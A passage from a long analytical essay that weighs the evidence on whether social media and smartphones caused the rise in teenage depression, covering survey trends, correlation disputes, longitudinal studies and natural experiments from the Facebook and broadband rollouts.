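Phones spread nearly everywhere, though. According to the summary of the World Happiness Report (2026), social media use is about equally common and follows similar patterns in all countries. Latin America combines high use with high youth wellbeing. In the Middle East and North Africa, 20% to 40% of users spend more than five hours a day on social media, and youth wellbeing has not fallen, although the heaviest users there report more stress and depression. Young people in English-speaking countries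 are unhappier than their "fairly typical" internet use can explain. The report's editors still conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries, but say it does not explain the whole decline.

That conclusion is defensible only if something else in those countries makes the same apps more harmful. One candidate is the loss of free play, which Haidt also blames, but Nordic parents are known for giving their children freedom, and Haidt counts the Nordic countries among those affected. The other factor might instead be weaker family and religious ties, or the kind of content that circulates in English. A researcher could test any of these explanations by stating it first and then checking it in countries other than the ones that suggested it. Until someone does, the differences between countries mean that smartphones on their own were not enough to produce the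 decline, which is a weaker claim than the one most readers take from *The Anxious Generation*.

### The improvement since 2021

In September 2026 the CDC published its survey for 2025. The share of students reporting sadness had dropped to 33%, as the table shows, and the share who had seriously considered suicide had fallen from 22% in 2021 to 14%. Reported suicide attempts fell from 10% to 6% over the same years, according to PhillyVoice's *The mental health of high school students continues to improve* (2026). SAMHSA's rate of depressive episodes also fell, from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024, according to AONL, an American association of nurse leaders, and then to 15.1% in 2025.

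A change in the survey's wording does not explain the recent fall in reported distress. The CDC's new report focuses on diet and exercise and omits much that earlier reports covered, but NPR's *Latest CDC report on youth behavior has some good news* (2026) quotes a doctor on the team that runs the survey in Massachusetts as saying that the questions have not changed. The fall also seems to weaken the idea that reported distress had risen only because teenagers became more willing to admit it, unless they have since become less willing again.

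Some of the improvement is surely recovery from the pandemic. In *Teen Mental Health Is Improving, CDC Finds* (Langreo, 2026), John Malloy of AASA, the school superintendents' association, said the improvement would look smaller without the COVID years. Twenge argues that recovery doesn't explain all of it. She told the New York Times that the declines were "very striking" because depression and suicidal thoughts were now lower than in 2019, which made this "a more longstanding trend in improvement".

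Some measures have recovered more than others. CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026) still classes sadness as worse than in 2015, and about a third of the rise since 2011 remains. Depressive episodes are nearly twice as common as in 2011, but SAMHSA has since let people answer its survey online as well as in person. CBS News reports that the agency has warned against comparing its treatment figures with those from before 2021, and the same caution seems wise for depression. Suicidal thoughts are back to about their 2009 level, when the CDC's figure was 13.8%, but in May 2026 Panchal described adolescent suicide rates as still high.

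The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, a long-standing critic of claims about media harm, thinks this is a problem for Haidt and Twenge. He argues in *New CDC Data Shows Remarkable Improvements in Youth Mental Health* (2026) that they relied heavily on these same surveys, which now show recovery while screen use "remains at historic highs". The figures on social media use mostly support him. In 2025, 36% of students said they used social media at least once an hour, compared with 37% in 2023, according to dpa-AFX's *Teen Mental Health Shows Improvement But Many Still Struggle, CDC Report Reveals* (2026).

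These measures are crude. The CDC first asked about social media in 2023, so it has no figures for the years when distress was rising, and asking how often people check an app does not measure changes in what they see there or how long they stay. But sleep has not recovered either. Only 24% of students got at least eight hours on a school night in 2025, against 23% in 2023, and the CDC reports that this share has fallen since 2015. If phones caused depression mainly by reducing sleep, it would be odd for depression to improve so much while sleep barely changed.

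Social media may still have done harm in the 2010s. Other causes could have reversed a rise that it started, and distress might have fallen further without the apps. Haidt and Rausch, writing before the CDC released its 2025 figures, said that the changes of the 2010s "are still with us today", which remains true of sadness and depression. But the improvement weakens the argument from timing, which is persuasive in large part because it is hard to imagine anything else big enough to move a whole country's teenagers so far. Sadness rose by nine points between 2011 and 2019, then fell by nine points between 2021 and 2025 while use stayed nearly constant, so other forces can evidently move it that much in four years. Part of the fall reversed a five-point jump during the pandemic, which was one such force.

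Researchers don't know why the numbers fell. Langreo reports that some experts credit schools, which hired more mental health staff. Treatment is a less likely explanation, since the share of adolescents receiving it was 29.8% in 2022 and 27.6% in 2025. Schools and parents have begun to restrict phones, but most American school bans came in 2023 or later, after depression had started to fall. Teenage drinking, smoking and marijuana use also fell over the same years, which may point to a cause broader than mental health care.

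Adolescent distress seems to have eased in Australia too. Critics of the smartphone thesis, citing the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, say that hospital admissions for self-harm have fallen nearly to their 2008–09 level. They also cite a large charity survey in which young people's distress has fallen sharply since 2022. Both series are weaker than the American ones, because admissions depend partly on which patients hospitals decide to admit and the survey does not use a random sample. Still, both improved before December 2025, when Australia began barring under-16s from social media accounts. Anyone who judges that law by national trends will have to allow for an improvement that was already under way.

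## The dispute between Haidt and his critics over the size of the correlation

If social media makes teenagers unhappy, its heaviest users should on average be unhappier than other teenagers. Researchers have run thousands of surveys on this, and Haidt and Rausch report that heavy users are nearly always worse off. Most of their critics accept that there is a link but dispute its size and direction, and the two sides have drawn opposite conclusions from some of the same data.

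### Orben and Przybylski's specification curve

Orben and Przybylski concluded in 2019 that the link was too small to justify a change in policy. They used specification curve analysis, a method that limits researchers' freedom to pick their results. Anyone who analyses a large survey has to decide which questions measure wellbeing, which measure technology use and which other factors to adjust for. With hundreds of thousands of respondents, even a tiny correlation counts as statistically significant, so researchers can present it as a finding. Orben, in *Improving Transparency*, blames this flexibility in analysis for false positives and conflicting results. In a specification curve analysis, researchers list every defensible combination of choices, run all of them or a large sample, order the results from most negative to most positive, and report the median.

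The three surveys had 355,358 respondents in all. The CDC's survey of high-school students and Monitoring the Future, which also covers school pupils, are American. The third, the Millennium Cohort Study, follows British children born around 2000. The teenagers in that study answered 24 questions about wellbeing, and their parents answered 25. A researcher could average any selection from either list, which gives about 50 million possible measures of wellbeing. The researcher could also choose among six ways to measure technology use and decide whether to adjust for other factors, which brings the total to 604 million possible analyses. Orben and Przybylski ran a sample of these. Counting the same way gave 372 analyses of the CDC data and 40,966 of Monitoring the Future.

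According to Orben, the median correlations between technology use and wellbeing ranged from −0.04 to −0.01 across the three surveys and moved closer to zero with control variables included. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. (This is more than the square of −0.04 because it is a median of squared results, and squares are positive even when the results are negative.) In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing*, the team said that knowing how long a teenager spends on devices would not help much in guessing how well that teenager feels.

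Orben and Przybylski then ran the same kind of analysis on other habits and traits. The negative link between wearing glasses and wellbeing was 1.45 times as strong as the one for technology use. The link for eating potatoes was about as strong as the one for technology use, and the link for sleep was up to 44 times as strong, according to Massive Science.

The potato comparison became famous, and it shows that surveys this large contain small correlations between almost any two things. But it can't show that technology is harmless. The correlation with potatoes probably reflects a third factor, such as family income, and a third factor can also hide a harm. If richer families buy more devices and have happier children, for instance, the correlation between devices and unhappiness will understate any harm the devices do.

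### Narrowing the question

In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues reran the analysis on the same three surveys. After reproducing the original result, they analysed each screen activity separately instead of combining social media with television, gaming and other uses. They also separated girls from boys, concentrated on mental health, and dropped some of the control variables. For girls' social media use, the median result was between −0.11 and −0.24 depending on the survey, or about 1% to 6% of the variation in their mental health. They also chose more alarming comparisons, reporting that the link was stronger than the one between girls' mental health and binge drinking or hard drug use.

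*Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* (2020) had already set out reasons for two of these changes. According to the paper, television has a weaker link with wellbeing than digital media does, so including it dilutes the result, and teenagers have watched less of it since 2010, so it cannot explain their growing depression. The second change concerns controls. If heavy use lowers a teenager's wellbeing by ten points, six of them because it keeps her up at night, a researcher who compares heavy and light users with the same amount of sleep will find a loss of only four points. But if some teenagers sleep badly for other reasons and pick up the phone because they are awake, the researcher is right to adjust for sleep. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which of these happened.

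Orben and Przybylski had already made some of the changes their critics requested in their analysis of the British data. The median link between technology use and well-being strengthened from −0.032 to −0.051, and was −0.069 for girls and −0.037 for boys. Wearing glasses still had a more negative link with well-being than technology use did. Separating the sexes therefore supports Haidt's case a little, but most of the critics' larger correlation seems to come from looking at social media alone and removing controls.

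A 2022 review by Jeff Hancock and colleagues produced a similar dispute. It combined 226 studies with 275,728 participants, according to ASCD's *Let's Stop Shaming Teens About Social Media Use*, and found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and wellbeing. The figure averages six outcomes: depression, anxiety, loneliness, pleasure and satisfaction with life, a sense of purpose, and social wellbeing. Such an average can hide opposing correlations. If social media use correlated at −0.15 with peace of mind and at +0.15 with closeness to friends, the average would be zero.

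Haidt and Rausch report that the same review found a correlation of 0.18 with anxiety and 0.13 with depression. The post *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, on Haidt's newsletter After Babel, gives the figures as 0.13 and 0.12. The discrepancy is fairly minor, since with either pair, the correlations explain between 1% and 3% of the variation.

The narrower figures are the right ones for a claim about depression. A doctor checking whether a painkiller damages the liver would not average liver damage with headache relief. The average is still useful to parents and governments, who also want to know whether social media leaves teenagers better or worse off on balance.

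Narrowing a claim becomes selective when researchers choose a group or an outcome because it gives the largest correlation. Haidt's focus on depression and girls is easy to defend, since he set out to explain depression and it rose more among girls. The focus on social media is harder to defend as a choice made in advance, because Twenge's 2017 book blamed screen time much more generally. A narrower claim also explains less, since a strong link among girls on social media does not explain the smaller rise in sadness among boys.

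Other teams have since used similar limits, which is a better test than another reanalysis of the original surveys. Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues, in *There is No Evidence that Social Media Use is Correlated with Adolescent Mental Health Problems*, restricted their review to 46 studies of young people's social media use and mental health, partly to answer the complaint that earlier reviews were too broad. They found a negligible link, which did not differ by sex, according to Simply Psychology's *Time Spent on Social Media & Adolescent Mental Health Problems*. Cotton and Gleeson (2026), in *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, describe a review of 37 studies covering nearly 80,000 people aged 10 to 24. It considered only anxiety and depression, and they were surprised to find "only a very weak link" with time on social media.

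These reviews count against the idea that blending alone made the link look small. Haidt could still object that 24-year-olds are not adolescents and that both reviews cover time in general, while his claim is about heavy use. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide* reports that teenagers who use no digital media are often slightly worse off than those who use it for about an hour a day, and that wellbeing declines with use above that. A correlation fits a single straight line to this curve, so it understates the gap between light and heavy users.

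### A small share of variance and a doubled risk

Haidt and Rausch's main example is a 2019 analysis by Yvonne Kelly and colleagues. It covered 10,904 fourteen-year-olds in the Millennium Cohort Study, one of the surveys that Orben and Przybylski used. Those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. Roughly a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys spent that long.

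The same group of teenagers can show both a doubled risk of depression and a link that explains a few per cent of the variation. If the sample has equal numbers of girls and boys, about 17.5% of the teenagers are heavy users. The depression rates below are invented to give a doubled risk, and for simplicity everyone who uses social media for less than five hours is in one group.

| Daily use | Teenagers | Depressed | Rate |
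|---|---|---|---|
| Five hours or more | 1,908 | 458 | 24% |
| Less than five hours | 8,996 | 1,080 | 12% |
| All | 10,904 | 1,538 | 14% |

For two yes-or-no measures, the correlation is the difference between the rates multiplied by the square root of [q(1 − q)]/[P(1 − P)], where q is the share of heavy users and P is the overall rate of depression. Here the correlation is 0.12 × √(0.144/0.121), or about 0.13. Its square, the share of variance explained, is 1.7%. Haidt and a critic could therefore both be right if he wrote that heavy use doubles the risk of depression and the critic wrote that it explains under 4% of the variance.

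The share of variance is small because hours of use are a poor predictor of whether any one teenager is depressed. In the table, 76% of the heavy users are not depressed, and 70% of the depressed teenagers are not heavy users. The doubled risk doesn't reflect how common heavy use is. If the whole link were an effect of social media, it would account for 229 of the 1,538 cases of depression, or 15%. This figure matters most for public health, but neither side usually gives it.

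Relative risks also depend on which groups researchers compare. Haidt and Rausch note that heavy use multiplies the risk of depression among girls by 2.65, against 1.22 for poverty. But the first number comes from comparing girls at the two ends of a scale, without those in the middle, while the second comes from comparing all poor girls with all other girls. Comparing only the richest and poorest girls might well give a larger number for poverty.

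Haidt and Rausch also cite a 2022 meta-analysis in which the odds of depression rose by 13% for every extra daily hour. They extrapolate that average use, about five hours a day, goes with a risk more than 50% higher than little or no use. This assumes that each hour, from the first to the fifth, adds the same proportion, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that light users do better than non-users and that fitting a straight line is misleading.

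In *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* (2026), Pickavance, O'Nions and colleagues, including Orben, translated a small association between social media use and mental health problems into numbers of pupils, using a survey from the English city of Bradford. If the association were entirely causal and nobody used social media for more than three hours a day, the prevalence of mental health problems would fall from 10.7% to 9.45%, or by about 13 pupils in every 1,000. The result does not fully support either side. A health service would welcome a reduction of that size, but it could account for only a small part of the rise in distress during the 2010s.

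### How well teenagers know their hours

Almost all of these figures depend on teenagers' own estimates of their use. The Millennium Cohort Study asked how many hours they spent on a normal weekday in term time on "social networking or messaging sites" such as Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp, according to *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*. The teenagers chose from eight bands, from "none" to "7 h or more". A girl who spends her evening messaging two close friends and a girl who spends it looking at strangers' photographs could tick the same box, though Haidt is mostly concerned about the second.

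Random mistakes in reported hours weaken a correlation. If only half of the variation in reported hours reflects real differences in use, a true correlation of 0.20 shrinks to 0.14. This favours Haidt, since the real link would then be stronger than the measured one. Systematic mistakes can inflate a correlation or even create one. Suppose depressed teenagers, 14% of a sample, use social media as much as the others but overestimate their use by an hour a day, perhaps because they feel guilty about it. If reported hours otherwise have a standard deviation of two, the survey will show a correlation of about 0.17 where none exists. That is roughly the highest figure Haidt and Rausch take from Hancock's review.

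In another paper, Orben and Przybylski used time diaries, in which teenagers record what they did on particular days. They concluded that diary screen time had no meaningful link with wellbeing, and that remembered hours matched the diaries too poorly to be useful. Twenge, Blake, Haidt and colleagues (2020) replied in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* that, in the same diary data, heavy users of social media were twice as likely to be depressed as light users, with the clearest pattern among girls. They listed six analytic decisions that they said had shrunk the link, starting with reliance on a linear correlation. If their finding is right, poor memory did not create the whole link. But it doesn't make remembered hours any more reliable, and Kelly's analysis and most of the others use them.

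### Which came first

In her *Nature* review of Haidt's book, Odgers argued that the link over time runs mainly from distress to social media use. She wrote that studies that find such a link suggest that "young people who already have mental-health problems use such platforms more often", or use them differently. Haidt and Rausch go through the three sources she cited in detail on After Babel and reply that they do not support this.

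Researchers usually test the direction of the link with a cross-lagged model, which needs at least two surveys of the same people. The model estimates whether use in the first survey predicts depression in the second among teenagers who were equally depressed at the start, and whether depression in the first survey predicts use in the second among teenagers whose use was equal at the start.

The first of Odgers's sources followed 2,891 Finnish adolescents for six years. Depressive symptoms predicted small increases in active social media use, but active use did not predict symptoms. Haidt's newsletter, After Babel, objects that the researchers measured sending messages and sharing updates, not total time, and compares this to judging sugar by studying people who eat fruit. That is a fair limit on the finding, but the objection also affects Haidt's evidence, because the British question that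 Kelly relied on counts messaging too.

The second source, which followed 597 Canadian pupils for one year, found that among girls, depression predicted later use (0.131, confidence interval 0.026 to 0.236) but use did not predict later depression. For boys, the estimate from use to later depression was 0.145 and narrowly missed statistical significance, as After Babel points out. The intervals are too wide for the study to settle much about either sex. After Babel also cites the correlation between use in the first year and depression in the second, which was about 0.25 for both sexes. This is weak evidence because it does not account for how depressed the pupils already were.

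The third source, Hancock's review, included 24 longitudinal studies. They showed no significant link from use to later distress (−0.04) or from distress to later use (0.00). This review therefore doesn't support Odgers, but the other two sources give her some support. She overstated what the three sources show, and After Babel goes too far in concluding that they provide no evidence for her view.

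After Babel cites three other studies against them. One followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, measuring their mental health in the first year, social media use in the second and mental health problems in the third. Those who used social media for more than three hours a day had a 60% higher risk of internalising problems than those who used none (confidence interval 11% to 131%). Distress that began between the first and second surveys could have raised both social media use and later problems.

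The second study used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, an American project that has followed more than 10,000 children from the age of nine or ten. Some children are always online more and always sadder than others, for reasons unrelated to which came first. Jason Nagata and colleagues therefore used a cross-lagged model that separates each child's usual levels of social media use and depressive symptoms from changes around those levels. When children used social media more than was usual for them, their depressive symptoms were higher a year later, by 0.07 standard deviations in one interval and 0.09 in the next for each standard deviation of extra use. Depressive symptoms did not predict later use.

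The third study, also of ABCD children, found that anxiety and depression at about nine and a half did not predict social media use at about thirteen and a half. After Babel counts it among three studies in which use predicted later depression, but by After Babel's own description, the researchers tested only whether anxiety and depression predicted later use. Few nine-year-olds are depressed, so the finding is weak evidence about whether a depressed 14-year-old goes online more.

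An effect of 0.08 standard deviations predicts very little about a child's later symptoms, but it is measured after adjusting for earlier symptoms, which account for most of the later ones. Its importance depends on whether it lasts. If half of a child's extra symptoms carried over each year, and every year of heavy use added another 0.08, the total would level off at 0.16. If none carried over, it would stay at 0.08 however long the heavy use continued.

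The newest longitudinal studies still disagree. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* reports on 1,195 Melbourne pupils followed from primary school into their late teens. The risk of marked depressive symptoms a year later was 6.3 cases per 100 higher among those who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than one. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13, which fits Haidt's claim about puberty. A London study of more than 2,300 young people, described in Birkbeck's *Heavy social media use in early adolescence associated with later depression*, found that those who spent over three hours a day on social networks at the start of secondary school were more likely to have symptoms of depression and anxiety two years later. The link with depression was stronger in girls but the link with anxiety was not, according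 to *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*.

The largest of these studies found no such effect. It followed more than 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester over three school years, according to PsyPost's *New large study finds little evidence that social media and gaming cause poor mental health in teens*. Ingram's *Social media and teen mental health* reports that time on social media did not predict later internalising symptoms in girls or boys. The pupils' age and the sample size do not explain the null result, since the sample was large and the pupils were in early to middle adolescence, when the Melbourne team found the largest effects. The choice of statistical model and adjustments may explain part of the difference.

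*The longitudinal impact of social media use on adolescent mental health* (Plackett, Sheringham and Dykxhoorn, 2022) used data on 3,228 young people in Britain. Two years after they were surveyed at 12 or 13, those who had been spending seven or more hours a day on social media scored 3.87 points worse on a questionnaire about difficulties than those who had been spending none. The gap shrank after adjustment for other factors.

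In 2026, Samantha Teague and colleagues combined 153 longitudinal studies of digital media. Correlations between social media use and later problems ranged from 0.09 to 0.21, and the link to depression was stronger in early adolescence, according to HealthDay's *Digital Media Tied to Risks for Child, Adolescent Mental Health and Development* (2026). The problems included problematic internet use, which is nearly another measure of heavy use. Ferguson told the Science Media Centre that, taken at face value, screen time "might predict barely 1% or less" of mental health outcomes. In *Screen Time and How Weak Meta-Studies Misinform Us* (2026), Ferguson adds that such reviews tend to miss studies that found nothing, which would make even the small average too high.

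On present evidence, the claim that distress leads to use and never the reverse looks wrong. Hancock himself calls cause and effect "a two-way street" in Scientific American's *Social Media Has Not Destroyed a Generation*. But knowing which came first does not establish a cause. If a girl's classmates start to exclude her in the spring, she may spend more time online by the summer and become depressed by the winter, and a longitudinal survey would record the use first.

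## What happened to mental health where Facebook and fast internet arrived

Surveys cannot show why a teenager started going online more, so economists have used natural experiments, comparing colleges or towns that got social media or fast internet at different times.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and added other American colleges in stages before opening to the general public in September 2006. During this expansion, students could join only with an email address from an admitted college. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) worked out when 775 colleges got access, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed newly added colleges. They matched these dates to the National College Health Assessment, a survey with more than 430,000 responses from students between 2000 and 2008.

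The survey had no question about social media, so the researchers could not tell who had an account. Instead they compared all the students at a college before and after Facebook arrived. Such a comparison needs a strong first stage, which is the effect of a policy or rollout on actual use. If few students had joined, the researchers could have learned little about the effect of joining. But by September 2005 the first 100 colleges had 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates, and in early 2006 about three-quarters of users logged in every day. Because the comparison covers whole campuses, it also includes spillover onto students who stayed off the site.

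To protect the colleges' privacy, the survey's owners told the researchers only the semester in which each college got Facebook. This sorted the colleges into four groups, from spring 2004 to autumn 2005. The researchers combined the questions about depression, anxiety, eating disorders and treatment into one index of poor mental health, with a standard deviation of one, and fitted this equation:

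Y = α + δ + βF + controls

Y is a student's score, α is a constant for her college, δ is a constant for the round of the survey, and F is one if her college had Facebook at the time and zero otherwise. The two constants replace the two subtractions in a simple difference-in-differences comparison, so β is the additional change at colleges that had Facebook.

The estimated effect, β, was 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. It fell to 0.077 when the researchers allowed each of the four groups its own straight-line trend. They calculate that an effect of 0.085 is about 22% as large as the effect of losing a job, and that it raised the share of students with probable depression by two percentage points, from a base of 25%.

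The harm was greatest among students whose age, sex, race and similar traits already put them at higher risk of mental illness. It was also greater among those who lived off campus or had credit card debt. Braghieri and colleagues suspect that these students compared themselves unfavourably with their classmates. As evidence, they note that after Facebook arrived, students thought their classmates drank more, but the amount students said they drank themselves changed much less. They found no significant evidence that Facebook harmed students by distracting them.

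The researchers also tested whether Facebook had merely made students more willing to admit to problems. If so, fewer students would have skipped the questions about mental health, and more would have reported sexual assaults or illegal drug use, but neither happened.

The researchers also compared students by how long they had had access to Facebook. In early spring 2006, for example, a first-year student at Harvard had had access for one full semester and a final-year student for more than three. Students with longer exposure had worse mental health, and five semesters of exposure raised the probability of a depression diagnosis by about 32%. This pattern held when the researchers compared only students at the same college in the same round of the survey, so differences between colleges cannot explain it. This comparison assumes instead that the usual gap in mental health between first-year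 and final-year students would have stayed the same without Facebook.

The rollout also allows a rough version of the spillover test described earlier, which shows no sign that spillover increased the harm. The rollout raised severe depression by 0.07 standard deviations, while an experiment that paid people to leave Facebook for a month found an effect of 0.09 on feeling depressed. Braghieri and colleagues think the similarity may mean that most of the harm came from students' own use, but they warn that the two studies differ in period, population and method.

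### Elite universities and community colleges

Facebook launched at Harvard and other elite universities first and reached community colleges late, so the order was not random. Dean Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, adds that it seems to have hurried to campuses where it heard that a rival might launch. Eckles, who has worked for Facebook, takes the study seriously but doubts that it provides strong evidence. Before Facebook arrived, students in the first group of colleges already had worse mental health than students in the last group, by about as much as the effect the researchers later estimated.

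A gap like this makes it harder to assume that both groups would have changed by the same number of percentage points without Facebook. Suppose 30% of students at early colleges and 20% at late ones are depressed, and something unrelated to Facebook raises both rates by a tenth. The rate would rise by three points at the early colleges and two at the late ones. A researcher comparing them would wrongly attribute the one-point difference to Facebook.

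The study relies heavily on this comparison because the first and last groups give the longest period in which one had Facebook and the other did not. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 (interval about −0.02 to 0.14) and is no longer statistically significant. It also loses significance without the last group. Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could bias the result downwards, because its students were more vulnerable and had Facebook for longest. Eckles answered that this vulnerability was a reason to doubt that their mental health would have changed in parallel with other students' without Facebook.

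The groups did not visibly drift apart before Facebook arrived, which supports the researchers' conclusion, though Eckles notes that the margins of error are wide enough that they could have drifted a good deal. Without the first group, the estimate is still positive and about two-thirds as large. Facebook probably did some harm to students' mental health, but the amount is very uncertain from this study.

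The data also provide little evidence about how long the harm lasts. The older regression method partly compares colleges that have just got Facebook with colleges that already have it, which is the error described earlier with the two towns. That method shows the harm staying roughly flat over time, while four newer methods that avoid the error show it growing. But the newer methods can estimate the harm for only two semesters after the one in which Facebook arrived, because after that no colleges without Facebook were left to compare.

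### How much of the rise in student depression Facebook could explain

Braghieri and colleagues also gave one of the few direct numerical estimates of how much social media contributed to the long-term decline in mental health. They estimate that Facebook's arrival raised the share of students who had been severely depressed in the past year by 2.96 percentage points. That equals 24% of the 12.15-point rise in this share between 2000 and 2019, after adjusting for a 2008 change in the survey's wording.

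They describe the assumptions behind this figure as strong. It assumes that students used Facebook about as much after 2005 as before, and that its effects neither changed over time nor built up with years of use. The finding that longer exposure did more harm counts against the last assumption. The estimate of 2.96 points is also statistically uncertain. It is significant at the 5% level, but its confidence interval could still run from just above zero to nearly half of the rise.

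The assumptions also make the figure less useful to Haidt than it looks. If use and effects both stayed constant, Facebook had made its whole contribution by about 2006 and would explain none of the later rise. Yet Braghieri and colleagues report that the number of 18- to 23-year-olds with a major depressive episode increased by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Social media could have caused part of that increase only if it became more harmful after 2006 or did more damage to people who started younger.

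The Facebook of 2005 had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of posts, and students used it mainly on computers. Braghieri and colleagues argue that their results still matter because people still compare themselves with others on today's platforms, and that personalised feeds, video and smartphones may have made the comparisons worse. They also acknowledge that some changes could have had the opposite effect, for instance if people now compare themselves with a broader group than their classmates. Either is plausible, but the rollout cannot show which happened. It also cannot show how 13-year-olds respond, because the survey covered only college students.

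### Broadband and adolescents

Several economists have studied the spread of fast internet instead of Facebook. This lets them look at younger people and later years, but it tests a broader cause, since a fast connection brings games, films, pornography, news and remote work as well as social media.

Golin found that broadband in Germany worsened the mental health of women, mainly those aged 17 to 30, but not of men, according to a summary in *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* (Arenas-Arroyo, Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger, 2022). She used answers to a long-running household survey and, much like the British study of broadband and civic life, based her comparison on how far homes were from older infrastructure. This assumes that people at different distances would otherwise have had similar mental health. Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues see another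 weakness in survey answers, because people who read about emotional problems online may start to describe their own feelings differently.

Hospital records are less vulnerable to that. In *Lost in the Net?*, Dante Donati and three colleagues linked Italian records from 2001 to 2013 to the spread of broadband across municipalities. Columbia Business School reports that they found a significant rise in mental health diagnoses, particularly among people who got broadband at a younger age. In an article for VoxEU, the Spanish researchers pointed out that neither this study nor the Facebook one focuses on teenagers since 2010, the group whose mental health has worsened most.

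Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues studied the spread of fibre-optic connections across Spain's provinces between 2007 and 2019. Homes that sign up for fibre may differ from others in ways that affect mental health, so the researchers used the number of lines installed in a province to predict the number in use. Suppose one province installs 20 more lines per 100 people than another, 10 more come into use as a result, and girls' diagnoses rise by five more per 10,000. If installation affects girls only through use, each additional line in use per 100 people adds half a diagnosis per 10,000 girls.

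The method also assumes that companies did not install lines faster in places where adolescents were going to become unhappier anyway. The main company, Telefónica, moved fastest where rivals threatened its older broadband business. It had 36% of that market in Albacete and 80% in Teruel, and by 2014 it had installed about ten times as many fibre lines per person in Albacete as in Teruel. The researchers call these two provinces similar, although output per person was about 40% higher in Teruel. They adjusted for such differences and found no consistent link between the pace of installation and a province's earlier income, population density or adolescent mental health.

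Fibre increased hospital diagnoses of mental health problems among girls aged 15 to 19. It had no significant effect on total diagnoses among boys of that age or people aged 20 to 24. Among girls aged 10 to 14, it increased diagnoses of drug abuse and self-harm. Of the results in these studies, this is the closest to evidence about the 13-year-olds at the centre of the smartphone debate.

The size of the effect is much harder to pin down. In *El acceso a la banda ancha y la creciente brecha de género* (2025), Fernández Kranz, one of the three researchers, summarises the version that they published in a journal. Its figures are far smaller than those in the working paper:

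| Effect of one standard deviation more fibre use on girls aged 15 to 19 | Working paper | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| All mental health diagnoses | +35.3% | +4.24% |
| Self-harm and suicide attempts | +112.3% | +13.5% |
| Deaths from suicide or self-harm (higher of two estimates) | +71% | +8.52% |

Every figure in the right-hand column is 12% of the one beside it. This uniform reduction suggests that the researchers kept their underlying estimates and changed the size of the increase in fibre use they were describing. But Fernández Kranz gives that increase as 0.067 lines per person, and the working paper's figures imply the same number.

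The discrepancy affects how much of the historical rise in self-harm fibre could explain. Suppose a province went from no fibre to 0.3 lines per person, which is about four and a half times 0.067. Self-harm diagnoses among girls would rise by about 60% of their average level on the published figure, and by about 500% on the working paper's. Hospital diagnoses of self-harm and suicide attempts among Spanish girls of this age increased fivefold between 2012 and 2019. The smaller figure would therefore make fibre one cause among several, while the larger would more than account for the whole rise. The larger figure is hard to believe, because the same diagnoses quadrupled among boys, for whom the researchers found no significant effect of fibre. Whatever raised the numbers for boys, whether distress or hospital practice, probably raised them for girls too.

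*Broadband Internet Access and Adolescent Mental Health in the U.S.* (Churchill and Johnson, 2026) uses the CDC's surveys of high-school students from 2009 to 2019. Adolescents in states with more broadband spent more time online, as the study's method requires. An increase of one standard deviation in broadband access went with a 9.3% to 16.5% rise in the share who had considered suicide. From a starting share of 13.8%, the national figure for 2009, that would be a rise of 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points. Both girls and boys were affected, but girls more. The comparison assumes that states where broadband spread quickly did not also change in some other way that made teenagers unhappier. That is a demanding assumption, because states are large and differ in their economies, schools and drug problems.

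Studies in different countries mostly agree that fast internet harms girls and young women, but they disagree about how. In Spain, girls with better access to fibre reported losing sleep and time with friends and family to the internet, and the researchers found no increase in online bullying. In the United States, broadband was associated with more cyberbullying and body dissatisfaction among girls, but with less sleep among boys. *High-speed internet and socioemotional wellbeing in adolescence and youth* (Colombo, Failache and Querejeta, 2025) studied the arrival of fibre in Uruguay. An earlier version, *High Speed Internet and Socioemotional Wellbeing in Uruguayan Youth*, reported that young people worried more, mainly because they were less satisfied with themselves, and found no sign that fibre had stopped them taking part in offline recreation. The internet may do harm in different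 ways in different places, but the disagreement makes it harder to argue that a single mechanism, such as lost sleep, caused the rise in distress across many countries.

### Results that point the other way

Kathryn Johnson, who wrote the American study of adolescents with Churchill, had earlier found that broadband improved wellbeing. *Broadband Internet Access, Economic Growth, and Wellbeing* (Johnson and Persico, 2024) compared American counties between 2000 and 2008. A 10% increase in the share of residents with access to broadband reduced suicides by 1.01%, and people reported better mental and physical health. The gains were mostly among people aged 25 to 64. Poverty and unemployment fell in counties where access grew, which the researchers think explains most of the fall in suicides.

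The two American results are compatible, since one covers working-age adults before most people had smartphones and the other covers high-school students in the following decade. Together they show that the measured effect of broadband is the sum of several effects, some of which can help while others harm. If a parent finds work because a town gets broadband, a teenager at home may benefit even while social media harms her. A study of broadband would then understate the harm done by social media.

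Studies of broadband can also overstate the harm done by teenagers' own internet use. *The Effect of Broadband Internet on Mental Health-Related Disability Insurance Claims* (Fernández Guerrico and Tojerow, 2025) found that broadband in Belgium increased disability claims for mental illness by 31%. The increase was concentrated among knowledge workers and people who could do their jobs from home, who appear to have swapped leisure for work. If broadband led some parents to overwork and become ill, their children might become unhappier too, which is the kind of cause Odgers stresses. A study could then wrongly attribute the children's unhappiness to their own internet use.

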